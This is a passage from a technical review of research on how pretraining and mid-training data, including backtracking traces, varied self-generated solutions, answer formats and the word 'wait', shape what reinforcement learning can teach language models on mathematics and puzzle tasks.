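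They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions cut off after the first result, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Every training set had 28 million tokens. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of this gain (3.75 points) came from better first results. Later corrections added only 0.3 points. Training on text with more checking therefore improved the models but did little to teach them to catch their mistakes.

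This evidence is more compatible with the Countdown results than it might seem. Kang and colleagues count only what follows a model's first complete result, so the team treats abandoning a failing approach before then as ordinary reasoning. In Countdown, most of the useful backtracking probably happens before that first result. Kang and colleagues also used fine-tuning with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

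A model may write out a check that has no effect on its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not generally make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. Models could solve many of the tested puzzles without writing any reasoning. Written reasoning became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Qwen's accuracy on Countdown rose from a low score to about 60%, which may have been close to a gain of that size, so its written search probably did contribute to its answers.

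The habit-poor version of OpenWebMath is the control that most directly addresses the objection. Both Llamas had read 8.3 million tokens of mathematics in the same format, so they should have improved by similar amounts if the habits were only a by-product of mathematical training. Cai and colleagues' experiment had a similar control, since its solutions without backtracks gave the models just as much practice at Countdown. Together these results are good evidence that something in text with checking and backtracking helps later reinforcement learning, at least on search puzzles and in models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

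There is weaker evidence that models must show these habits often before reinforcement learning starts, which Gandhi and colleagues suggest by calling the habits necessary. Even a rare habit can become more common during training if it earns rewards. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-Small-24B made one of the largest gains although it almost never verified or backtracked at first.

It is also unclear which part of such text helps. A solution that backtracks contains a second approach to the problem as well as the decision to switch. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective solutions help because they expose the model to more varied reasoning.

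### Varied solutions from the model itself

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* tests variety more directly, with text that the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote itself. Aswin RRV and colleagues used 64 heuristics based on the mathematician George Pólya's book on problem solving, *How to Solve It*. Some are close to the four habits, such as checking the result or solving an easier problem first. Others involve drawing a figure or introducing a variable, and one is simply to adopt a tone of determination and hope.

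The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a GSM8K question, a description of one heuristic and four worked examples of its use.
2. Sample 128 solutions and discard those with a wrong final answer.
3. Score the rest for how well they follow the heuristic, using a separate reward model, and keep the best one.
4. Repeat this for the other heuristics and questions, train the model on the collected solutions, and then apply GRPO.

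Although RRV and colleagues call training on these solutions mid-training, it is closer to supervised fine-tuning, because it trains an instruction-tuned model on questions paired with answers.

The method was compared with STaR, an older form of self-training in which the model attempts each question once and its correct solutions go into the training set. When the model fails, it is given the right answer and writes an explanation that leads to that answer. The table gives average pass@64 in percent over six mathematics benchmarks.

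| Training before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| STaR | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 2 heuristics | 47.4 | 43.0 |
| 4 heuristics | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| 8 heuristics | 46.8 | 44.1 |
| 16 heuristics | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 32 heuristics | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| 64 heuristics | 48.2 | 47.6 |

The version with 16 heuristics led the one with no extra training by 1.4 points in pass@64 before reinforcement learning and by 3.9 points after it. The gap widened mostly because reinforcement learning lowered the other model's pass@64, while the 16-heuristic version kept its range of solutions and gained slightly. Average pass@1 after reinforcement learning rose less, from 16.9% to 18.4%. On AIME 2025, the best mid-trained version reached a pass@64 of 23.3%, compared with 16.9% without mid-training, a difference of about two questions out of 30.

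Scores in the table did not rise steadily with the number of heuristics. After reinforcement learning, versions with two, four or eight heuristics did no better than the untreated model, and the version with 32 did worse than STaR. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 heuristics worked well because each GRPO group had 16 rollouts, enough to include most of the approaches the model had learned. Consistent with this, eight heuristics were best on three of four benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained with groups of eight. But group size doesn't explain why 64 heuristics did better than 32 on Llama. The error bars cover repeated sampling from the trained models, not repeated training, so chance could account for some of the differences.

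The 16-heuristic version trained on 16 solutions per question, so the amount of text could also explain the result. RRV and colleagues tested this by comparing two sets of 7,408 solutions, one with a single solution to each of 7,408 questions and the other with 16 solutions to each of 463 questions. After reinforcement learning, training on the second set led to scores about 7% higher in relative terms, so varied solutions to the same question seem to help even when the number of examples is equal.

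### How reinforcement learning combines the approaches

RRV and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the approaches in one solution to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The 16-heuristic model used more than one approach in 7 of its 30 solutions (23.3%) before reinforcement learning and in 17 (56.7%) afterwards. Each training example had followed a single prescribed heuristic, so the model had not simply copied these combinations.

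They offer a partial explanation based on a single update. Suppose the model is almost certain of its next token and leaves only a small probability ε for all the others. An update with learning rate η and advantage A then changes the chosen token's probability by about ηAε². If instead N tokens share the probability equally, the change is about

ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

When ε is 0.01, the factor multiplying ηA is 0.0001 in the first case. In the second case, it is 0.25 for two tokens and about 0.06 for 16. Training can therefore still shift probability between continuations when a model has several likely ones, though each shift is smaller when there are more of them. When an attempt fails, most of the probability its token loses goes to the other common continuations, which may start different approaches.

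This better explains how alternatives could survive training than why several would appear in one solution. Combining approaches also doesn't ensure sound reasoning. In one published example, the corners of an octagon are randomly coloured red or blue. The trained model restates the problem, breaks it into 13 steps and considers a simpler analogous case, but it gives a probability of 35/128 when the correct value is 115/256.

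### How much this answers the worry about distillation

Llama wrote these solutions itself, so they largely avoid the problem with OctoThinker's distilled traces. The improvement over the untreated model must therefore come mostly from selecting and reinforcing what Llama could already do when prompted.

RRV and colleagues also compared their method with distillation from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, using 16 of its solutions for each question. After reinforcement learning, the self-generated data gave a better pass@64 and a similar or better pass@1. The self-generated solutions were also more varied, with an estimated 13.8 effectively different solutions in a set of 16, compared with 10.9 for the distilled ones. The comparison may be unfair to distillation, because RRV and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens during reinforcement learning and the distilled model wrote long, repetitive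 ones.

The method still relied on some outside help, since people chose the heuristics, a separate model ranked the solutions, and Meta had already tuned Llama to follow instructions. It also helped a stronger model less. Before reinforcement learning, even the method's best version lowered the average pass@64 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 51.4% to 50.5%, perhaps because Qwen's solutions were already varied.

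### When the example solutions are wrong

RRV and colleagues disagree with Gandhi and colleagues on whether the example solutions have to be correct. When they trained Llama on solutions that followed the heuristics but ended in wrong answers, it did worse after reinforcement learning than the untreated model on all six benchmarks.

A study of web search supports the findings of Gandhi and colleagues. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, primed small models with search records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The records showed habits such as comparing sources and recovering from errors. After reinforcement learning, models primed on records with wrong final answers did about as well as those primed on records with correct ones.

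The difference may arise because wrong answers fail for different reasons in each task. A failed Countdown solution can consist entirely of valid arithmetic and sensible attempts that never reach the target. A failed web search can also include many sound steps. GSM8K questions are much easier, so a wrong answer usually means the model misread the question or made a false step, and training on it teaches that mistake. None of these studies tested this explanation by separating unsuccessful reasoning from invalid reasoning.

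Cai and colleagues provide some indirect support for this idea. Their models could still benefit from solutions with wrong answers, but training failed almost completely when they paired each solution with a different question. The mismatched examples had just as many backtracks in the same format, but the reasoning was unrelated to the problem.

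## Which learned answer style reinforcement learning makes dominant

A model's training text usually contains several ways of writing out a solution, such as a short Python program, a few lines of prose, or a long monologue full of second thoughts. A base model trained on all of them can produce any of them, and reinforcement learning then changes how often each appears. Reinforcement learning made Python more frequent in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but outsiders can't tell how much of that model's training text used this style. Researchers can trace a style from training text to answers much better when they chose the text themselves or the developers published it.

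### Three formats in one mixture

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. Nearly every training mixture contained mathematical documents from two public collections. The mixtures also included up to three sets of questions and answers, each with a format that a simple text search can recognise.

| Set | Questions and answers | Author of the solutions | Format |
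|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | a Python function with a fixed name |
| OpenMathInstruct-1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 14 million | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | prose with a boxed answer |

This was pretraining, not mid-training, but it let the researchers control all the data used to train the models before reinforcement learning. They then ran PPO on GSM8K training questions, with eight rollouts per question and an all-or-nothing reward. When a model answered in code, they ran the code and used its output as the answer. Code was therefore a much more reliable way to answer for these small models than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could not run its programs.

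A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets began by mixing their formats. Within the first pass over the questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose fastest during that switch. By the end, the accuracy of its most common answer out of 64 had risen by about 5 points, but pass@64 had fallen slightly. By the definitions used so far, this is sharpening with some loss of range.

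The gain does not seem to require the loss of range. The main runs used a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.001. Removing it made little difference. With a coefficient of 0.01, the model still moved towards TinyGSM's format but kept some answers in prose. It reached about the same pass@1, and its pass@64 stayed level.

The result also depended on the algorithm. Models trained with GRPO also concentrated on one format, but less smoothly. In one run, the model seemed to be settling on prose, then suddenly switched to TinyGSM's format, and accuracy dropped before recovering. Under GRPO, even the stronger KL penalty did not preserve the other formats, perhaps because the software applies the penalty differently in the two algorithms. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration. In each round, the model samples 64 answers per question, and the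 original base model is fine-tuned on the correct ones. This produced only a mild shift towards one format and a lower final accuracy. They suspect that returning to the base model each round slowed the shift.

### When the less accurate format took over

In most of the 150-million-parameter runs, the model settled on the format that was most accurate before reinforcement learning, even when that format was not the most common. One mixture contained TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1. The base model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct-1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM's format within the first pass.

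With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct-1, the result reversed. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but the model ended up using OpenMathInstruct-1's format. Its overall accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning. GRPO produced the same reversal, and in that run the accuracy never recovered.

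Model size also affected which format became dominant. After training on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to prose, although prose was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one depended on simple code. When the mixture contained only the two code sets, with four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1, the larger model moved to OpenMathInstruct-1's format, while the small model moved to TinyGSM's.

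So neither the initial share nor the initial accuracy reliably predicts which format will dominate. The initial accuracies are also hard to compare, because each is measured only on the questions where the model used that format. If a model uses TinyGSM's format mostly on easy questions, the format will look more accurate than it is. Making the model answer every question in each format would remove this problem.

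### How a small advantage compounds

A simple calculation shows why the switch can be so fast. Suppose a model writes 30% of its answers in style A and 70% in style B, and that A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%. Suppose also that each update makes every correct answer 10% more probable relative to the wrong ones. The total weight of style A then grows by 6% per update (60% of 10%), and that of style B by 4%. After t updates, the odds of A against B are

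odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × (1.06 / 1.04)^t

| Updates | Share of style A (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 50 | 53 |
| 100 | 74 |
| 200 | 95 |

Each update changes the odds by less than 2%, but after 200 updates the style that began in the minority has almost replaced the other. If the gap in accuracy were half as large, this would take roughly twice as many updates.

This version assumes each style's accuracy stays fixed, so the more accurate style always ends up dominant, even if it takes longer when the other style starts out more common. In real training, a model also gets better at whatever it practises. Suppose each update raises a style's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points times its share of the answers. Style B, with 70% of the answers, then improves faster than A.

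If A starts 20 points ahead in accuracy, as before, it still grows to half of the answers in just under 50 updates. But if A starts only 5 points ahead, at 45% against 40%, B's higher starting frequency lets it catch up in accuracy after about 70 updates, when A makes up only about a third of the answers. From then on, B is both more common and more accurate, and A's share shrinks.

Something like this may have happened with the eight copies of OpenMathInstruct-1, which probably narrowed TinyGSM's lead in accuracy. Faster improvement in prose answers could also explain why the larger model came to answer mostly in prose. Zhao and colleagues tested neither explanation. This calculation also doesn't account for the failed run, where the drop in overall accuracy suggests that the training was unstable too.

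In the same calculation, a style that starts at odds of one in a million, with a fixed 20-point advantage in accuracy, would make up half of the answers after about 725 updates. But at those starting odds, a run with 2,048 rollouts per update, as in OctoThinker, would sample the style only about once every 490 updates, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce.

### Improvement within a format

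Switching formats accounted for only part of the improvement. PPO also improved a 150-million-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had trained on TinyGSM alone, which had no other instruction format to abandon. The model's answers also came to follow TinyGSM's style more closely, for example by copying the question into the function's opening note and using the same kind of quotation mark each time. These details can hardly have made the answers more correct, so they probably became more common because they appeared in answers that earned rewards.

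In another comparison, the pretraining mixture contained one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM. Models trained on more copies finished with higher accuracy, and the one trained on the most copies had the largest RL gain. This supports the claim about RL gains, at least for very small models tested on the kind of problem that the repeated data contains. More copies also raised pass@64, but PPO did not raise it further in any of these models.

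A test on harder questions gives better evidence that something other than format improved. Zhao and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter models with PPO on GSM8K questions only, then tested them on MATH500.

| Question-and-answer sets in pretraining | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
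| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct-2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 10.2 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, MMQA | 34.6 | 44.4 | 9.8 |
| All three formats | 33.4 | 43.8 | 10.4 |

The three models trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 gained about 10 points, and the other two gained 4 to 5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gains to both OpenMathInstruct sets, because both contain problems derived from MATH. Their results support this only for OpenMathInstruct-2, since adding four copies of OpenMathInstruct-1 to TinyGSM did not increase the gain. OpenMathInstruct-2 is much larger and its solutions are in prose, so the difference could be due to the size of the dataset or to the style or quality of its solutions.

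GPT-4.5 classified the errors that disappeared after training. For most models, the largest groups were misread questions and faulty algebra or logic, not arithmetic mistakes. However, pass@1 barely changed on recent AIME problems.

### Where "wait" comes from

The best-known stylistic feature of long chains of thought is the word "wait" before the model rechecks a step. Many people took the word's spread during reinforcement learning as a sign that the model had discovered reflection. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often the word appears in open models' answers to MATH500 questions over the course of training.

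Olmo 3 7B is the most informative case, because its developers released copies from every stage of training. "Wait" appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces, and was 4.94 in the finished base model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to that base raised the rate to a peak of 17.0, and the released model used the word 12.4 times per 1,000 tokens. The word was therefore already common before reinforcement learning, which increased its use further.

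The timing suggests that the mid-training data is responsible, but not which part of it. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% during the same stage, so a lot else changed too. A human panel also judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective.

The comparison across models is broader. Kou and colleagues call the word absent if it appears less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

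| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL on a base without it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| RL on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral bases with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, so the models learned a good deal without using the word "wait". Unsuitable prompts probably inflate this figure, since the same Qwen2.5-32B base starts at 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% depending on the setup. After zero-RL, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "wait" at most three times on each of five further benchmarks. Similar expressions, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it in Kou and colleagues' runs from Qwen2.5-Math.

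Fine-tuning on traces is more likely to introduce words like "wait", but which words the model picks up depends on the traces. After such training, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B rarely wrote "wait" and instead used "but" and "perhaps" very often.

The run that started from Qwen3-4B was the exception among the zero-RL runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000, mostly in real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. This is possible, but it makes the general claim harder to test, since almost any word that appears after RL could have been latent before it.

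### The same word under different recipes

Reinforcement learning can make a style that the base model already has either more or less common. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Their final model used "wait" at 0.81 times the base's rate, while the developers' run had reached 1.58 times the base's rate at the same step. With a small KL penalty, the rate barely changed. The base model and its training text were the same in these runs, so the difference must come from the reinforcement learning.

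They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word "wait", on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not occur once in about 3 million tokens.

Answer length was an obvious possible explanation for the word's decline. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had run past the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward, and the average answer shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens during training. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word still almost disappeared, even among answers that finished within the limit.

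As a control, they inserted the neutral word "Next," in the same solutions. Reinforcement learning also reduced its frequency, to about 12% of the earlier rate. This suggests that much of the decline came from Qwen returning to the way it wrote before the fine-tuning, although "wait" declined more than "Next,".

The planted "Wait," also served little purpose, because it opened sentences in solutions that were already correct. Training on such solutions teaches a model to write the word, but not necessarily to find mistakes after it. Olmo 3 learned the word from traces that probably contained many real corrections, so the word may have helped it earn rewards. The Countdown experiments fit this explanation, since Llama kept backtracking through reinforcement learning after priming on solutions that actually backtracked. Planting "wait" only where a solution corrects an error would be a better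 test.

### Too little reasoning data in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* reports an experiment that changed the amount of reasoning text in mid-training. When a version of the base model had too little, its answers did not grow longer during reinforcement learning, and it did not develop backtracking or verification. This fits the finished model's use of the word "wait", which became common in mid-training and multiplied afterwards.

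This comparison is better controlled than the one across model families, because both versions come from the same development effort. But a base with less reasoning data is probably also worse at mathematics. The developers' standard set of about 13,300 mathematics questions leaves out any that the final base model solved in all eight attempts. If the weaker version was trained on the same set, more of the questions would have been too hard for it, and the resulting lack of rewards could also have kept its answers short.

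The missing backtracking and verification are better evidence than the flat answer length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model, tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. The model's answers kept getting longer anyway, which the paper calls "length inertia" and attributes to a loss that gives longer answers more credit.

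The prompt can also keep a model from using a style it has learned, just as it kept Qwen from showing some of its ability. Olmo 3's mid-training text contained little special formatting, and its developers found that simple prompts worked much better for zero-RL than prompts with the usual thinking tags.

These experiments suggest that earlier text supplies most of the styles a model can use, and that reinforcement learning sets how often it uses each one. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported, since a different algorithm or KL penalty can lead to a different mix of styles from the same base model. The claim about earlier text holds better for words and formats than for the behaviour behind them. By GPT-4o's count, verification and backtracking became common in Mistral-Small-24B's answers during zero-RL training by Zeng and colleagues, yet Kou and colleagues found "wait"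 only seven times in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model. If GPT-4o's labels are right, a model can start checking its work regularly while hardly ever using the usual word for it.

### What the word signals

Conversely, a model can write "wait" when there is nothing to correct. In one solution, the final Olmo 3 model used the word 36 times, including once in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The count also depends on the sampling temperature. At a lower temperature, the final model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit.

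Kou and colleagues measured how closely the word "wait" follows real errors. They took the first steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue from both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| Model | "Wait" after an error (%) | "Wait" after correct steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | 47.1 | 19.9 |
| After RL | 73.7 | 25.4 |

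Reinforcement learning made the model's use of "wait" more sensitive to errors, so the increase was not just empty repetition. But the trained model still wrote "wait" after a quarter of the correct passages. If 5% of passages contained an error, only about 13% of the passages followed by "wait" would contain one, compared with 11% for the base model. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it counts the word whether or not the model then fixes the mistake.

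Using a language model to label the behaviour can also mislead, because the model may mislabel sentences. Kou and colleagues had a panel of people with PhD-level training label 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and from a late stage of its reinforcement learning. When the labels were weighted to represent all sentences, the share that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. A small Qwen model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it marked revisions in the base model's text that the panel did not. A second language model's labels showed a rise, as the panel's did. Sixty sentences are too few for a precise estimate, but the human labels suggest that Olmo 3 revised its work more often after reinforcement learning, which the count of "wait" could not have established by itself.

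## How much exposure a skill needs before reinforcement learning can extend it

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses the styles it already has (sharpening). Researchers disagree about whether it can also enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before (expansion). There is good evidence for both views, but it comes from different models and tasks. Two groups have therefore pretrained their own models to control how much exposure each model had to a skill before reinforcement learning.

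### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave base models and their RL-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most of its mathematics models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in tests of programming and of mathematics with images.

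Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the collection. Scores are in percent.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
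| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. At 128 questions per step, the model had by then gone through the 2,000 problems about 29 times, so part of the drop may come from overfitting to a small set. Of the five other algorithms the team tried, three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's pass@256. These results are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning failed to widen the model's range than that it always narrows it.

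The lists of solved problems support this. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

A model with a thousand attempts may get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the solutions that reached the right answer. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, they first removed any problem that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning. They could judge six of the remaining rarely solved problems, and the model had a sound solution for five of them.

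Memorization is harder to rule out, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete some AIME 2024 questions word for word. But Llama-3.1-8B, which completed none of them, also caught up with its trained version.

Yue and colleagues explain their results with a version of the sampling argument. Pretraining makes it possible for a model to find rewarded answers, but it also keeps the model from finding solutions that pretraining made very unlikely. Distillation can get around this, because the new solutions come from another model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the base model at every number of attempts.

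### Reports of new skills

Other groups found that reinforcement learning expanded what models could do, mostly on invented tasks. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models learned to compose functions in new ways during reinforcement learning, and describes this as acquiring new skills by combining old ones. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built families of synthetic programming problems to test whether a model can learn to solve a family after failing at it in every one of many attempts. They conclude that it can, "but only when trained wisely".

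*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the arithmetic game Countdown, after removing every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a longer form built on it. The model still learned to produce these solutions. Before training, it could write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so on puzzles that such expressions would solve, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training.

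Results on invented tasks are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but they usually failed on problems that combined two of them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Pretraining text contains a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming, but probably very few invented tasks. This could explain the disagreement, but nobody outside the companies that trained Qwen and Llama knows what data they used.

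### Arithmetic stories with a known history

Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by generating all of the training text. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals.

Each story describes a network of quantities linked by basic arithmetic, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. Here is an invented example with three operations. North Zoo has 3 lions, 2 more elephants than lions, and no other animals. South Zoo has twice as many animals as North Zoo. How many animals does South Zoo have?

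1. North Zoo has 3 + 2 = 5 elephants.
2. North Zoo has 3 + 5 = 8 animals.
3. South Zoo has 2 × 8 = 16 animals.

The story leaves out that the total is the sum of lions and elephants, so the model has to supply the second step itself. A program then checks the value of each quantity in the model's solution and which other quantities were used to compute it. A solution that gives North Zoo 6 elephants but still arrives at 16 counts as wrong. Every pass@k score in the study uses this rule, so lucky guesses can hardly affect the results.

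The same network can also be written as a story about schools, with different words but the same arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues could therefore change the difficulty of the training text separately from its wording.

### Questions just past the trained range

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a base model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model solved nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on it four times, with about 200,000 questions per run, changing only the difficulty of the questions between runs.

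On problems within the pretraining range, every run raised pass@1 and none raised pass@128. Training on questions with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both sets of harder problems beyond that range, by up to 42 points, which counts as expansion by the definition used so far. The model also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, although neither stage of training included problems of that length.

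The rewards during training suggest why the difficulty of the questions mattered. Rewards rose when the model trained on questions with 9 to 12 or 11 to 14 operations. They stalled at 7 to 10 operations, where the model was already usually right, and at 17 to 20, where it was almost always wrong, as expected from how GRPO calculates advantages.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities only when pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the questions lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The evidence for the second condition is good, but the evidence for the first is weaker. Given 128 attempts, the base model already solved nearly every problem within the pretraining range, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise there.

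A related experiment in the appendix kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the difficulty of the pretraining problems. Models that had seen more of the longer problems, near the top of the pretraining range, scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but the RL gain was largest at a moderate share. When these problems made up 20% of the text, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less at larger shares. Choosing data for the largest RL gain would therefore have produced a worse final model than using a larger share of the longer problems.

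### A new setting at 0.1% and at 1%

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much of a new setting a model must see before reinforcement learning can extend its skills to that setting. They pretrained models on zoo stories with 2 to 20 operations and added school stories of the simplest kind, with only two operations. The school stories made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text. They then gave each model the same reinforcement learning, on equal numbers of zoo and school questions with 2 to 20 operations.

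The models learned to solve longer school problems, even those with 20 operations, when school stories made up 1% of pretraining, but not when they made up 0% or 0.1%. The largest improvement in pass@128 was about 60 points. Rewards stayed flat for the models with 0% or 0.1% and rose for the others.

This experiment varied exposure to a fairly small part of the skill. Every model had already learned from the zoo stories how to carry out long chains of arithmetic, so it mainly had to learn from the school stories how the same relations are expressed in a different vocabulary. But on the longer problems, the models' correct solutions often had structures unlike those in the zoo data, especially when the models had seen more school stories in pretraining.

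Two further experiments show that the 1% threshold depends on the rest of the training. The table sets them beside the main one.

| School stories in pretraining | School questions in RL | Transfer to school stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations | 50% | none |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | strong |
| 1%, two operations | 0% or 1% | little |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | strong |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | substantial |

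In the last row, 0.1% exposure was enough, even though the reinforcement learning included no school questions. The difference is that those school stories covered the full range of difficulty. By contrast, the model in the third row had 1% exposure in pretraining but made little progress on school stories until they were also about 10% of the reinforcement learning questions, at which point pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

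### Dividing the compute

The third main experiment introduced mid-training. Zhang and colleagues returned to the base model trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and used a fixed amount of computation to train it further, with mid-training, reinforcement learning, or mid-training followed by reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations, mixed with some easier ones so that the model would keep its ability to solve them.

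To compare the costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Training on one token takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter. In reinforcement learning, a token takes about 10, with 2 to generate it, 2 to run the reference model and 6 for the update. One token of reinforcement learning therefore counts as 10/6, or 5/3, of a mid-training token, and the total is

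T = (5/3) × N × r × L

where N is the number of questions, r is the number of rollouts per question (6) and L is the length of each rollout with its question (2,048 tokens).

The main text of the paper compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, at 1,024 questions per step. By the formula, those 100 steps cost

(5/3) × 102,400 × 6 × 2,048 ≈ 2.10 billion tokens,

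or about twice as much as the mid-training. The appendix has the figures that match. It pairs 100 steps with 2.10 billion tokens, and 1.05 billion tokens with 50 steps. The likeliest explanation is that the main text misstates one of the two amounts. If it doesn't, the model trained only by reinforcement learning had twice the computation of the model that only went through mid-training.

The appendix also repeats the comparison at larger budgets, where the costs do match. The best division depended on the difficulty of the test:

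- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1.
- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on it gave the best pass@1.

With a budget of 2.10 billion tokens, giving 20% to reinforcement learning means about 1.68 billion tokens of mid-training and 20 steps of reinforcement learning, while giving it 80% means 0.42 billion tokens and 80 steps. Mid-training on problems of a certain length seems to make a model reliable at that length efficiently, and reinforcement learning seems to help more with longer problems.

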